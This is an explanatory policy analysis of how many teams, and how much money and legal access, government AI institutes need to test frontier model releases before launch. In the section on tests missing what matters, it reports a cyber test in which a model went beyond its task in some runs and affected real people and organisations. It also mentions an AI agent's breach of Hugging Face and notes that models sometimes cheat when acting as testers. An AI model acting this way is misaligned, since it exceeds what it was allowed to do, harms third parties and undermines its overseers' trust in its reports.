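If developers released 24 models a year and each test lasted four weeks, an average of about 1.85 tests would be under way at any time. This is the number of releases a year multiplied by the length of a test in years (24 × 4/52).

Two teams would miss more than a third of the models, even though they look like enough, because releases are unevenly spaced. Both teams may be idle one month and receive three models the next. A test before release has to start when the developer gives access, so a model that arrives while both teams are busy goes untested.

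Telephone engineers had the same problem with calls that arrived when every line was in use. In 1917 the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published a formula for the share of calls an exchange would lose. With c teams in place of telephone lines, it gives the share of releases missed:

share missed = (a^c / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

c! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to c, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. With two teams, the top of the fraction is 1.85²/2, or about 1.70, and the bottom is 1 + 1.85 + 1.70, which gives 37 percent. Three teams would miss 19 percent, four 8 percent, and five 3 percent.

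If developers released 48 models a year instead, eight teams would miss about 2 percent of them. Doubling the number of releases does not require doubling the number of teams, because a larger group more often has a team free.

More than one estimate is needed because neither the number of releases nor the length of a test is settled. CAISI took up to about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and the American plan is for access up to 30 days before release. The table gives the smallest number of teams that would miss at most 5 percent of releases.

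| Releases to be tested | Number a year | Teams, three-week tests | Teams, four-week tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic: new flagships | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten developers: new flagships | about 20 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: all releases | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Ten developers: all closed models | about 65 | 8 | 9 |
| Ten developers: open-weight models too | about 90 | 9 | 11 |

Shorter tests would require far fewer teams. If an institute settled for one-week tests, like the preliminary check of Kimi K3, three teams could cover all 35 releases from OpenAI and Anthropic.

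The formula assumes that releases come at random and independently of each other. Actual launches come in clusters, so an institute would normally miss more of them than the formula predicts.

The launch dates of the 35 releases give a rough check on the formula. Suppose every developer had given access exactly three weeks before launch, and each team had taken the next model as soon as it was free. Two teams would have missed 14 of the 35 releases (40%), three teams seven (20%), four teams three (9%) and five teams one (3%). The formula predicts 40%, 21%, 10% and 4%. So over the whole year, these two companies' launches were about as bunched as random ones would be. Launches by all ten developers could be more tightly bunched, because there are more rivals to respond to.

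With four teams, all three misses would have come after 21 September, so coverage in the autumn would have been worse than the yearly average. OpenAI and Anthropic made 15 releases from September to November, a rate of 60 a year. At that rate, five teams would miss about 15 percent of releases, and an institute would need seven teams to miss less than 5 percent.

The problem is easier than the formula suggests, partly because an institute can choose which releases to miss. It would prioritize GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.4 nano, for example. Five teams covering 35 releases a year would also spend only about 39 percent of their working time testing unreleased models. They could spend the rest building new tests or examining open-weight models that are already out.

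### What a team costs

We assume that a team large enough to cover every risk area once has 20 people, with five each on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards, and the model's own behaviour (autonomy and alignment). Five is a modest number for completing every step of a test in three weeks.

The best published estimate for such staff is from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which put the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year. It multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings, equipment and administration. It chose 1.8 because NIST's internal operations cost about 1.78 times as much as its salaries. It used the same figure for every employee and acknowledged that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

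A team of 20 would therefore cost about $7 million a year. But an institute also has to build tests, manage its staff and pay for computing. The Institute for Progress estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, and $52 million for all of its technical and policy work. Leadership, support staff, contracts, computing and other overheads would raise the total by up to about 62 percent, to $84 million.

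The last column below adds $24.6 million to the cost of the teams, then adds 62 percent. It assumes three-week tests.

| Releases to be tested | Testers | Cost of testers | Cost of the whole institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic: new flagships | 60 | $21 million | about $75 million |
| Ten developers: new flagships | 80 | $28 million | about $85 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: all releases | 100 | $35 million | about $95 million |
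| Ten developers: all closed models | 160 | $56 million | about $130 million |
| Ten developers: open-weight models too | 180 | $63 million | about $140 million |

Covering about 90 releases costs less than twice as much as covering 11, because a small institute spends most of its money on building tests and running the organisation, and those costs grow slowly as it tests more models. Once a government pays for an institute that can test flagships properly, adding the other releases is relatively cheap.

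These totals could be too high, because the teams that test releases might also build tests in quiet periods. If they did all the building, the institute that covers 35 releases would cost about $57 million. That seems optimistic, because AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and a team that had to set such a project aside every few weeks would take much longer.

The totals are more likely to be too low than too high. The Institute for Progress assumed that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the staff who build them could later move to running them. But models have already become too capable for the Zero Energy test, and if cyber tests become outdated within months, those staff will have to keep building replacements.

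The think tank's method implies that computing would cost about $6 million a year, which could also be an underestimate. Running 35 models on 50 week-long tasks, ten times each, would cost about $40 million at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

The size of a team matters even more. Two teams that spend three weeks on each model would complete about 21 tests a year if developers offered them 35 models, and AISI actually tests about 14 to 21 a year. Yet AISI has more than 100 technical staff, enough for five teams of 20. Many of them do research instead of testing, but a thorough test may also take far more than 20 people. With 40 people to a team, the institute that covers 35 releases would cost about $150 million.

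Dividing each institute's budget by its output gives a wide range. AISI's budget works out to $4 million to $6 million per model tested, so testing 35 models would cost $150 million to $220 million. CAISI's works out to about $0.6 million per evaluation, or about $22 million for 35 evaluations. However, AISI's figure includes research and grants that have little to do with any particular model, and several CAISI evaluations may cover a single model. The $95 million estimate falls between these totals, which gives it some support, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

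### What the institutes have now

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that this was the same amount as in each of the previous two years. Over roughly the same period, yearly releases from OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 11 to 35.

CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million, enough for 43 technical employees at $350,000 each if CAISI spent the money on nothing else. The loan's second year is now over, so unless some of the loan is left, CAISI is back to about $10 million, enough for 29.

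AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing and can give out more than £15 million in research grants.

News reports compare these budgets differently. In November, ABC News put CAISI's at about one-eighth of AISI's, while in July Transformer gave AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. The estimates differ mainly because ABC News left out the loan and counted only CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer counted $15 million. If AISI's budget is $89 million, it is nearly nine times CAISI's by the first count and 5.9 times by the second. ABC News's figure implies a British budget of about $80 million, so the article may have used a different exchange rate. The lower ratio describes 2026 more fairly,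 though the higher one better reflects what CAISI has without another loan.

Transformer also reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the same ratio applies to technical staff, CAISI has about 30, enough for one and a half teams. Even if all of them tested unreleased models full-time, they would miss roughly half of the 35 releases.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government's October budget package included another £120 million ($161 million) for AISI. Spread over three years, that would raise AISI's annual budget to about £106 million ($142 million). On the estimates above, this would be enough to test every closed model from all ten developers and most of the open-weight ones, if AISI spent the money on testing.

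According to the Institute for Progress, CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because a test of GPT-6 Astra costs about the same whichever government pays.

### What the American proposals would buy

CAISI's current budget cannot cover even the flagship models, so there are several proposals to give it more money, ranging from $20 million to $155 million a year.

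| Proposal | Yearly sum | What it would buy | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | 34 more posts | Congress had yet to agree a budget in mid-November |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Slightly more of the present work, and a basis in law | House committee approved it in June |
| Representative Obernolte's figure | $100 million | About five teams, with separate test builders | Amendment withdrawn in June |
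| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Core tests for the gravest risks | Close to the President's request |
| Institute for Progress, equipped version | $84 million | About 110 people to build and run tests | Think-tank proposal |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff and secure computing | Think-tank proposal |

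The request for $27 million is the most detailed. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would add $16 million to a base of $11 million. This is the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's budget by more than half. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gave the new total as $28 million. The extra million matches an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work.

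Of the 34 new posts, 29 are technical, including five for evaluation scientists and two for senior cyberattack specialists. Added to its existing staff, these hires might give CAISI enough people for three teams. By the formula, three teams running three-week tests would miss about 2 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships and 21 percent of all their releases. But that would leave nobody to build new tests, so no one should expect this budget to cover more than the flagships.

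NIST's targets look much more modest. With the extra money, CAISI would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. The extra money works out at $4 million for each additional report in 2027 and about $2.3 million from 2029. These targets are a bad measure of testing because they count only published reports, so CAISI could test every flagship and still miss them. They also predate the reported halt to CAISI's public assessments.

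Congress seems unlikely to provide the full amount. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for 2027. Part of that would go to a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips, so CAISI could have less money for testing than it had in 2026. The Senate's appropriators published their own draft, which also covers NIST, on 12 November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Congress has until 11 December to reach a settlement.

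H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriations bill. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer explains that the figure comes from a House rule that limits how much new bills can authorise, so it isn't an estimate of what CAISI needs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the money would let CAISI do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

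The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, agrees that $20 million is too little. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. In July, Obernolte repeated that the true figure would be "closer to $100 million". He had also put $100 million in a broader draft AI bill, which he had not introduced by July. His figure is close to the $95 million estimated here for covering all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases.

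The Institute for Progress describes two versions of CAISI. The $26 million version would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and hidden back doors, but would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. The $84 million version would run many more tests, more often, and carry out all of CAISI's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

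If each person costs $350,000, the larger centre would have about 39 people to monitor AI progress and run evaluations, and another 70 to develop evaluations and standards. The 39 would form about two teams, which would leave 40 percent of the 35 releases untested. The centre would test those releases only if most of the 70 also helped run tests.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in about mid-2025, makes the largest proposal. The proposed centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff, enough for four to seven teams, but it would also give emergency assessments to the president and do its own safety research. Its computing facility would be disconnected from other networks and secure enough to resist a foreign government. The centre could then run models on its own machines with full access to their trained parameters,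 which some tests require. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the security would make it expensive. The plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027, and CAISI has not yet received any of the money.

The administration could also increase CAISI's budget without waiting for Congress. CAISI's $11 million is less than a fifth of the $57 million that NIST spends on AI, and the Institute for Progress estimated that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70 percent of its laboratory funding. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff. The institute considers such payments and staff loans too piecemeal to support even the $26 million version. Moving money within NIST looks more promising, but it would take funds from laboratories that the President's budget request already cuts.

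### Whether money would bring in the people

Money helps only if the institute can hire people, and the skills it needs are in high demand. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would take more resources, according to FedScoop.

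Federal pay rules limit what those resources can do. The $195,200 salary in the think tank's estimate is the most that an employee in Washington could earn on the ordinary federal pay scale in 2025. NIST budgeted salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for CAISI's new specialists. Doubling CAISI's budget would let it employ more people at these salaries, but it wouldn't make the jobs more attractive.

NIST can get around the limit by using special pay scales for senior scientists. The Federation of American Scientists recommended using those, along with faster hiring and retention bonuses. H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too. A low cap could restrict hiring more than the budget does.

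AISI's experience suggests that pay is not the decisive obstacle to hiring. Its highest salary below senior leaders is £145,000, almost identical to the top of the American scale, yet it has built a technical staff of more than 100 in about three years. The Star says they include alumni of OpenAI and Google. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

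AISI attributes its appeal to more than salaries. It was designed to work like a start-up inside government, with early access to leading models, plenty of computing power and the prime minister's backing. CAISI might not recruit as well with the same pay, because many of its recruits would have to turn down jobs in San Francisco, where AI companies probably pay more than they do in London. Still, a government can evidently build a large technical team without matching AI companies' salaries.

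CAISI has attracted good people too. Transformer reports that many consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

CAISI has recently had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting as CAISI's director, and other staff had left, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

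Higher pay would not have prevented Burns's removal, because he had already accepted the job when the White House decided he could not keep it. Most people with the right experience work at AI companies, and they may now wonder whether that will count against them. AISI has also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, since September 2025, so lacking a permanent leader does not necessarily stop an institute from working well. A sudden dismissal probably discourages recruits more than a vacancy does.

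Some people told the Associated Press that the closer link with the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. H.R. 9363 might also help by establishing CAISI in law, which would make it harder to abolish and make its jobs more secure and easier to fill. Neither the closer link nor the bill would stop a president from removing another director.

Even with stable leadership, CAISI would need time to turn new money into tests. NIST expects its 34 new posts to provide the work of only 25 full-time staff in the first year, because it cannot fill them all at once. CAISI would need about 70 more technical staff to reach 100, and the Federation of American Scientists expected recruitment on that scale to happen 12 to 18 months into its plan. If Congress provided the money this December, CAISI might have its five teams in the first half of 2028, but it would need seven by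 then if OpenAI and Anthropic kept up this autumn's pace.

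## Obstacles that more staff and money would not remove

Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. But AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026 because Anthropic did not give it the model. A bigger budget would not have changed that, nor would it change who picks launch dates, which models stay hidden, or how quickly tests become outdated. Law, diplomacy or better science could remove some of these obstacles, but not all.

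### Access depends on consent

According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, AI labs decide case by case who may use their most advanced models, and their standards are fragmented. In September the US government also influenced those decisions, in a way that disadvantaged AISI.

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to give others access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before.

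A likely reason is a request that Politico reported on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, a senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. It is unclear when the White House first made the request, and therefore whether Anthropic was following it when it withheld Mythos 5.1.

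On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and would no longer object to developers giving Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It also said that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, had lobbied for the change. Narayan confirmed the change the next day and said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

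AISI's access was uncertain for longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. The reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI and Anthropic made nine releases in that time. AISI is known to have tested one of them early, GPT-6 Astra, which launched on 3 September. So an American review doesn't have to exclude a British one if the developer allows time for both.

Parliament could require a government test before a developer sells a frontier model in Britain. That would compel a developer that simply preferred not to take part. It would not have settled the September dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between following British law and doing what the White House wanted. They could have avoided the choice by launching later in Britain, but AISI would then have tested the models after customers elsewhere already had them.

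Diplomacy can remove this obstacle, and in October it apparently did. But Britain regained access by persuading another government, which can change its mind. The United States is in a stronger position because the leading developers are American and Congress could require them to submit to testing. No federal agency now has clear authority to require it. If courts treated models or their answers as protected speech, a law requiring testing would also need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court.

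### Developers usually choose the date

An institute also needs access early enough to finish its tests and leave the developer time to act on the results. The US government tried to arrange this through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework would let developers ask whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

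The order's thirty days are a maximum, and a developer can offer two days or none. The period ends when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The order's classified benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so it might not identify a model whose main danger is biological.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline and presented it to companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so what is known comes from people at the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September said that the definition amounted to telling developers "you know what I mean". The administration did not let people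 at the August meeting photograph the document, so companies are partly relying on memory.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and its legal basis, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Other governments also need those documents. It is unclear whether any of these governments count as trusted partners, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted seven weeks before the dispute over AISI became public.

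The framework reportedly requires high-security storage, limits on who can use the model, and detailed access logs. These rules protect the developer's secrets, but they could prevent an institute with 100 testers from letting all of them work on the model.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results are more reliable when the model will hardly change afterwards. But the developer then has less time to fix what testers find, and more to lose by delaying the release. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for fixes, but testers would have to check that their results still applied to the final version.

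Reviews by two governments make the timing harder. If the US government took its full 30 days and AISI then needed three weeks, a model would wait 51 days. OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new flagship every 68 or 69 days on average, so the reviews would take up about three-quarters of the time between releases. Few companies would volunteer to wait that long when a rival was about to launch. The two governments could test at the same time, as AISI and CAISI did in 2024, but only if the US government agreed.

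A law could solve most of the timing problem by setting a minimum testing period, but customers would wait longer for useful models and security fixes. If lawmakers exempted minor updates, someone would have to decide which updates were minor before anyone had tested them.

### When the government steps in after launch

The US government can also change a launch date or reverse a launch. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a confidential letter. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to both models unless the company had a licence. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users and restored them on 1 July.

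Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" requirement, which lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence to export something. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. According to the essay, this rule probably does not cover an ordinary customer, who sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code.

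The department could respond that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished software as this kind of export. The order's legal basis therefore looks uncertain, and by 23 June someone had challenged it in court. If the order was valid, it presumably covered AISI's staff too, since it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

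This happened even though AISI had tested the models before launch and CAISI had tested them around the time of launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around the safeguards, and was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. A developer that cooperates with testers therefore cannot be sure that the government will let its model stay on sale.

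On 26 June OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release, and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day, 13 days later than planned. OpenAI said it did not think this process should become the long-term default, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

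Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this a licensing system in all but name. He made the charge in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, and the full argument appears in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence. But he argues that no developer could treat a "voluntary" request as optional after the government forced one company's models off the market, then asked its main rival to limit a release, and later approved the wider launch. He also warns that secret rules would let a president favour friendly companies, and wants Congress to set public requirements that courts can review.

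The administration's answer is Section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limits only what agencies can do under that section. The order leaves their existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department used its export powers instead. The disclaimer can therefore be accurate even if Conner is right about how developers experience the system.

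The evidence supports Conner on GPT-5.6, where OpenAI changed its plans and waited for approval. It doesn't show that every flagship needs permission. This pressure on developers probably helps the US government see more American flagships before release. But a model submitted out of fear won't necessarily be tested thoroughly, and the same pressure temporarily reduced Britain's access.

### What the law requires before release

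None of the main laws that apply to frontier developers requires a government to test a model before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to forcing developers to disclose whether outsiders tested a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

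The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, signatories are expected to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but the evaluators need not be government bodies. The AI Office's power to evaluate a model without the developer's consent is for investigations, not for routine testing before release.

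| Jurisdiction | What a developer must do before or at release | Government test required first? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No specific duty to have a frontier model tested | No |
| United States (federal) | Nothing; it may offer a covered model up to 30 days early | No |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No |
| European Union, AI Act | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and notify the Commission | No |

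Legislators could change every entry in the last column. Only a requirement that applied in the developer's home country would reliably delay a launch worldwide, though the EU market is large enough that some developers might wait for EU approval before launching anywhere. Congress has bills to work from, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts to address some of these problems.

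### Chinese and other open-weight models

An American or British law would do little about developers that neither country governs. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai can publish a model's parameters without asking CAISI or AISI. The August framework excludes open models and reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

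The exclusion also leaves out open models from American companies, which the government could more easily reach. Officials told the industry in August that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Adding them could bring in American developers, but a source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

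Washington has also considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches, or putting the models' developers on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has published a model's weights. Regulating the models directly would be harder, because Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to do so, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

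Such measures would affect who uses a Chinese model in the United States, but CAISI would not get the model any earlier, and a criminal elsewhere could still download it. They might help indirectly if a developer agreed to early testing in return for access to American customers. Otherwise, early access would require an agreement with the Chinese government or Chinese companies.

Diplomacy could in principle remove this obstacle, but the September dispute is discouraging. Britain and the United States disagreed about who should go first even though they are close allies and their institutes had tested models together. China would have more reason to worry that American testers would learn how its models work or find weaknesses to exploit. Western institutes will probably keep testing most Chinese models after customers have access, although they can sometimes test them before the weights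 are released, as they did with Kimi K3.

### Models used only inside a company

A company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, for example to write software, run experiments or train the next model. There is then no launch date to prompt a test, and counts of releases leave the model out. An institute could report that it had tested every released model while the most capable model in the world remained untested.

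Keeping a model inside a company prevents misuse by the public, but someone could still steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against its operators' wishes. Axios's September article cited an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The breach showed that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but these reports can't replace testing because they come after the incident.

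Outsiders can't easily tell which models a company is using internally. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, said that if companies were building or testing potentially harmful abilities, "we wouldn't know". Developers can show governments such models voluntarily, and the June order lets them ask about models still under development. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The companies write these summaries themselves, so the state still depends on what they choose to examine.

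A law could remove much of this obstacle if the duty to test began when a company first used a model internally, instead of when it released the model. The government would also need a way to find out about the model, such as inspections or mandatory reports of large training runs. Even then, someone would have to choose which versions to test, because companies develop models continuously and make many intermediate versions. Staff might also start using a version before the testers arrived.

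### A test can miss what matters

Even with better access, testers could miss something a new model does, because they design tests around the abilities they expect. For example, AISI had looked for weaknesses in Mythos 5's safeguards before the June launch, but seven weeks after launch it discovered the incident that made it pause its highest-risk cyber tests.

In the test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and was testing the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary users of Fable 5 therefore faced a different risk, but a test meant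 to measure hacking skill had revealed a problem with the model's behaviour.

A test result can also go out of date when the developer changes the model or users find new ways around its safeguards. The report that apparently led to the June export controls came within three days of launch, although outside testers had already looked for such workarounds.

Better science could reduce this problem. Researchers might learn to predict a new ability from earlier models, or to tell which updates make earlier test results unreliable. A law could require developers to report important changes and resubmit the model. Some uncertainty would remain, because testers cannot try every request that millions of users will make.

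### Whether public testers must fall behind

A more pessimistic view is that governments cannot keep up even if developers cooperate fully. Total testing work is the number of releases times the work per release, and both are growing. The number of releases from OpenAI and Anthropic has grown by about 80 percent a year since 2024, and the tokens needed to test a model at the edge of its ability may grow 3.5 to 6 times a year. If both trends continued, an institute that tested every release would need roughly 6 to 11 times as many tokens each year as the year before.

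Public bodies grow much more slowly. CAISI's appropriation stayed flat for three years, and AISI's yearly output had not clearly risen by the end of 2025.

Governments can also fall behind while they fund and hire testing teams. Suppose a government decided today to fund five teams, which would miss only about 4 percent of the two companies' current releases if each test took three weeks. If hiring took 18 months and the number of releases kept growing by 80 percent a year, the companies would be making about 85 releases a year by the time the teams were ready. Five teams would then miss 28 percent of them, according to Erlang's formula. The government would need nine teams to get below 5 percent, and hiring the other four would take more time. AI companies can expand without waiting for a legislature, and they can use their own models to speed up development.

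There is a good counterargument for flagship models. Conner names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead among American developers. Flagship releases from OpenAI and Anthropic grew from six to 11, or about 37 percent a year. At that rate, they would reach about 18 after another 18 months, and testing them would take four teams instead of three. Most of the growth in releases came from smaller and specialised models, many of which need less testing than a flagship.

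Testers can also reuse many of their tools and tests, and computing is getting cheaper. As AI models improve, they become harder to test, but they can also take over more of the testing work, such as writing code, running experiments and reading transcripts.

AI assistants help less with the most difficult parts of a test. Old tests cannot measure the limits of models that always pass them, and METR found that models could not yet design useful new ones. People still have to check an AI tester's work because models sometimes cheat. More assistants also cannot shorten a single long run, or a study in which human volunteers learn a laboratory skill.

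Governments will probably fall behind if they try to test every release in equal depth, but the evidence doesn't show that they must fall behind on flagship models. The most important missing figures are how many staff hours a test takes and how fast that number is growing, neither of which AISI or CAISI publishes.

If AI tools kept the staff hours needed per flagship constant, the work would grow by about 37 percent a year, as fast as the number of flagships. AISI's extra £120 million, spread over three years, would raise its budget by about 60 percent, enough to cover a year and a half of that growth. If staff hours per flagship doubled every year, the work would multiply by about 2.7 each year, and the same increase would cover less than six months of growth.

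## Ways to cover more releases

An institute that cannot fully test every release can shorten some tests, start earlier, share the work with another institute or rely on outside evaluators. Legislators can also give it more time before each launch, or slow the launches. Shorter tests and more time before launch would add the most coverage for the money.

### Short tests for updates

Of the 35 releases that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the year to November 2026, 24 were not flagships. For many of these, an institute could repeat only the tests that changes from the previous version might affect. The developer would first say what it had changed, such as the training, the tools or the safeguards. Testers would then run a small set of tasks on both the old and new versions. If the scores were close, they would test only the affected areas in more depth. Otherwise, they would run a full test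 of the new version.

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by comparing benchmark scores. Developers of such models can also be exempt from publishing a summary of their risk reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

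A small change in version number can hide a large change in the model. GLM-5.3 sounds like a minor update to GLM-5.2, but it was far better at writing attack code. Japan's institute saw this only after correcting its settings. Testers with only a week might have missed the mistake and reported a dangerous update as harmless.

The side-by-side results are therefore a better guide than a model's name to how much testing it needs. But they show changes only on the tasks that testers chose. An institute could fully test a few randomly chosen updates to learn how often its short tests miss something.

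A law would also have to define which updates matter. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier developers, uses "substantial modification" to mean a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights. This could cover Anthropic's October tool for running many agents at once. But the definition is circular, because a change qualifies only if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The bill would give regulators 180 days to write clearer criteria.

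### Testing during training

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. An institute with an early copy can connect its tools, work out how to get the model's best performance and start the slowest tests. When the final version arrives, testers repeat a small part of the work and investigate any differences. If testers could do two weeks of a three-week test on the early copy, they would need only one week with the final version.

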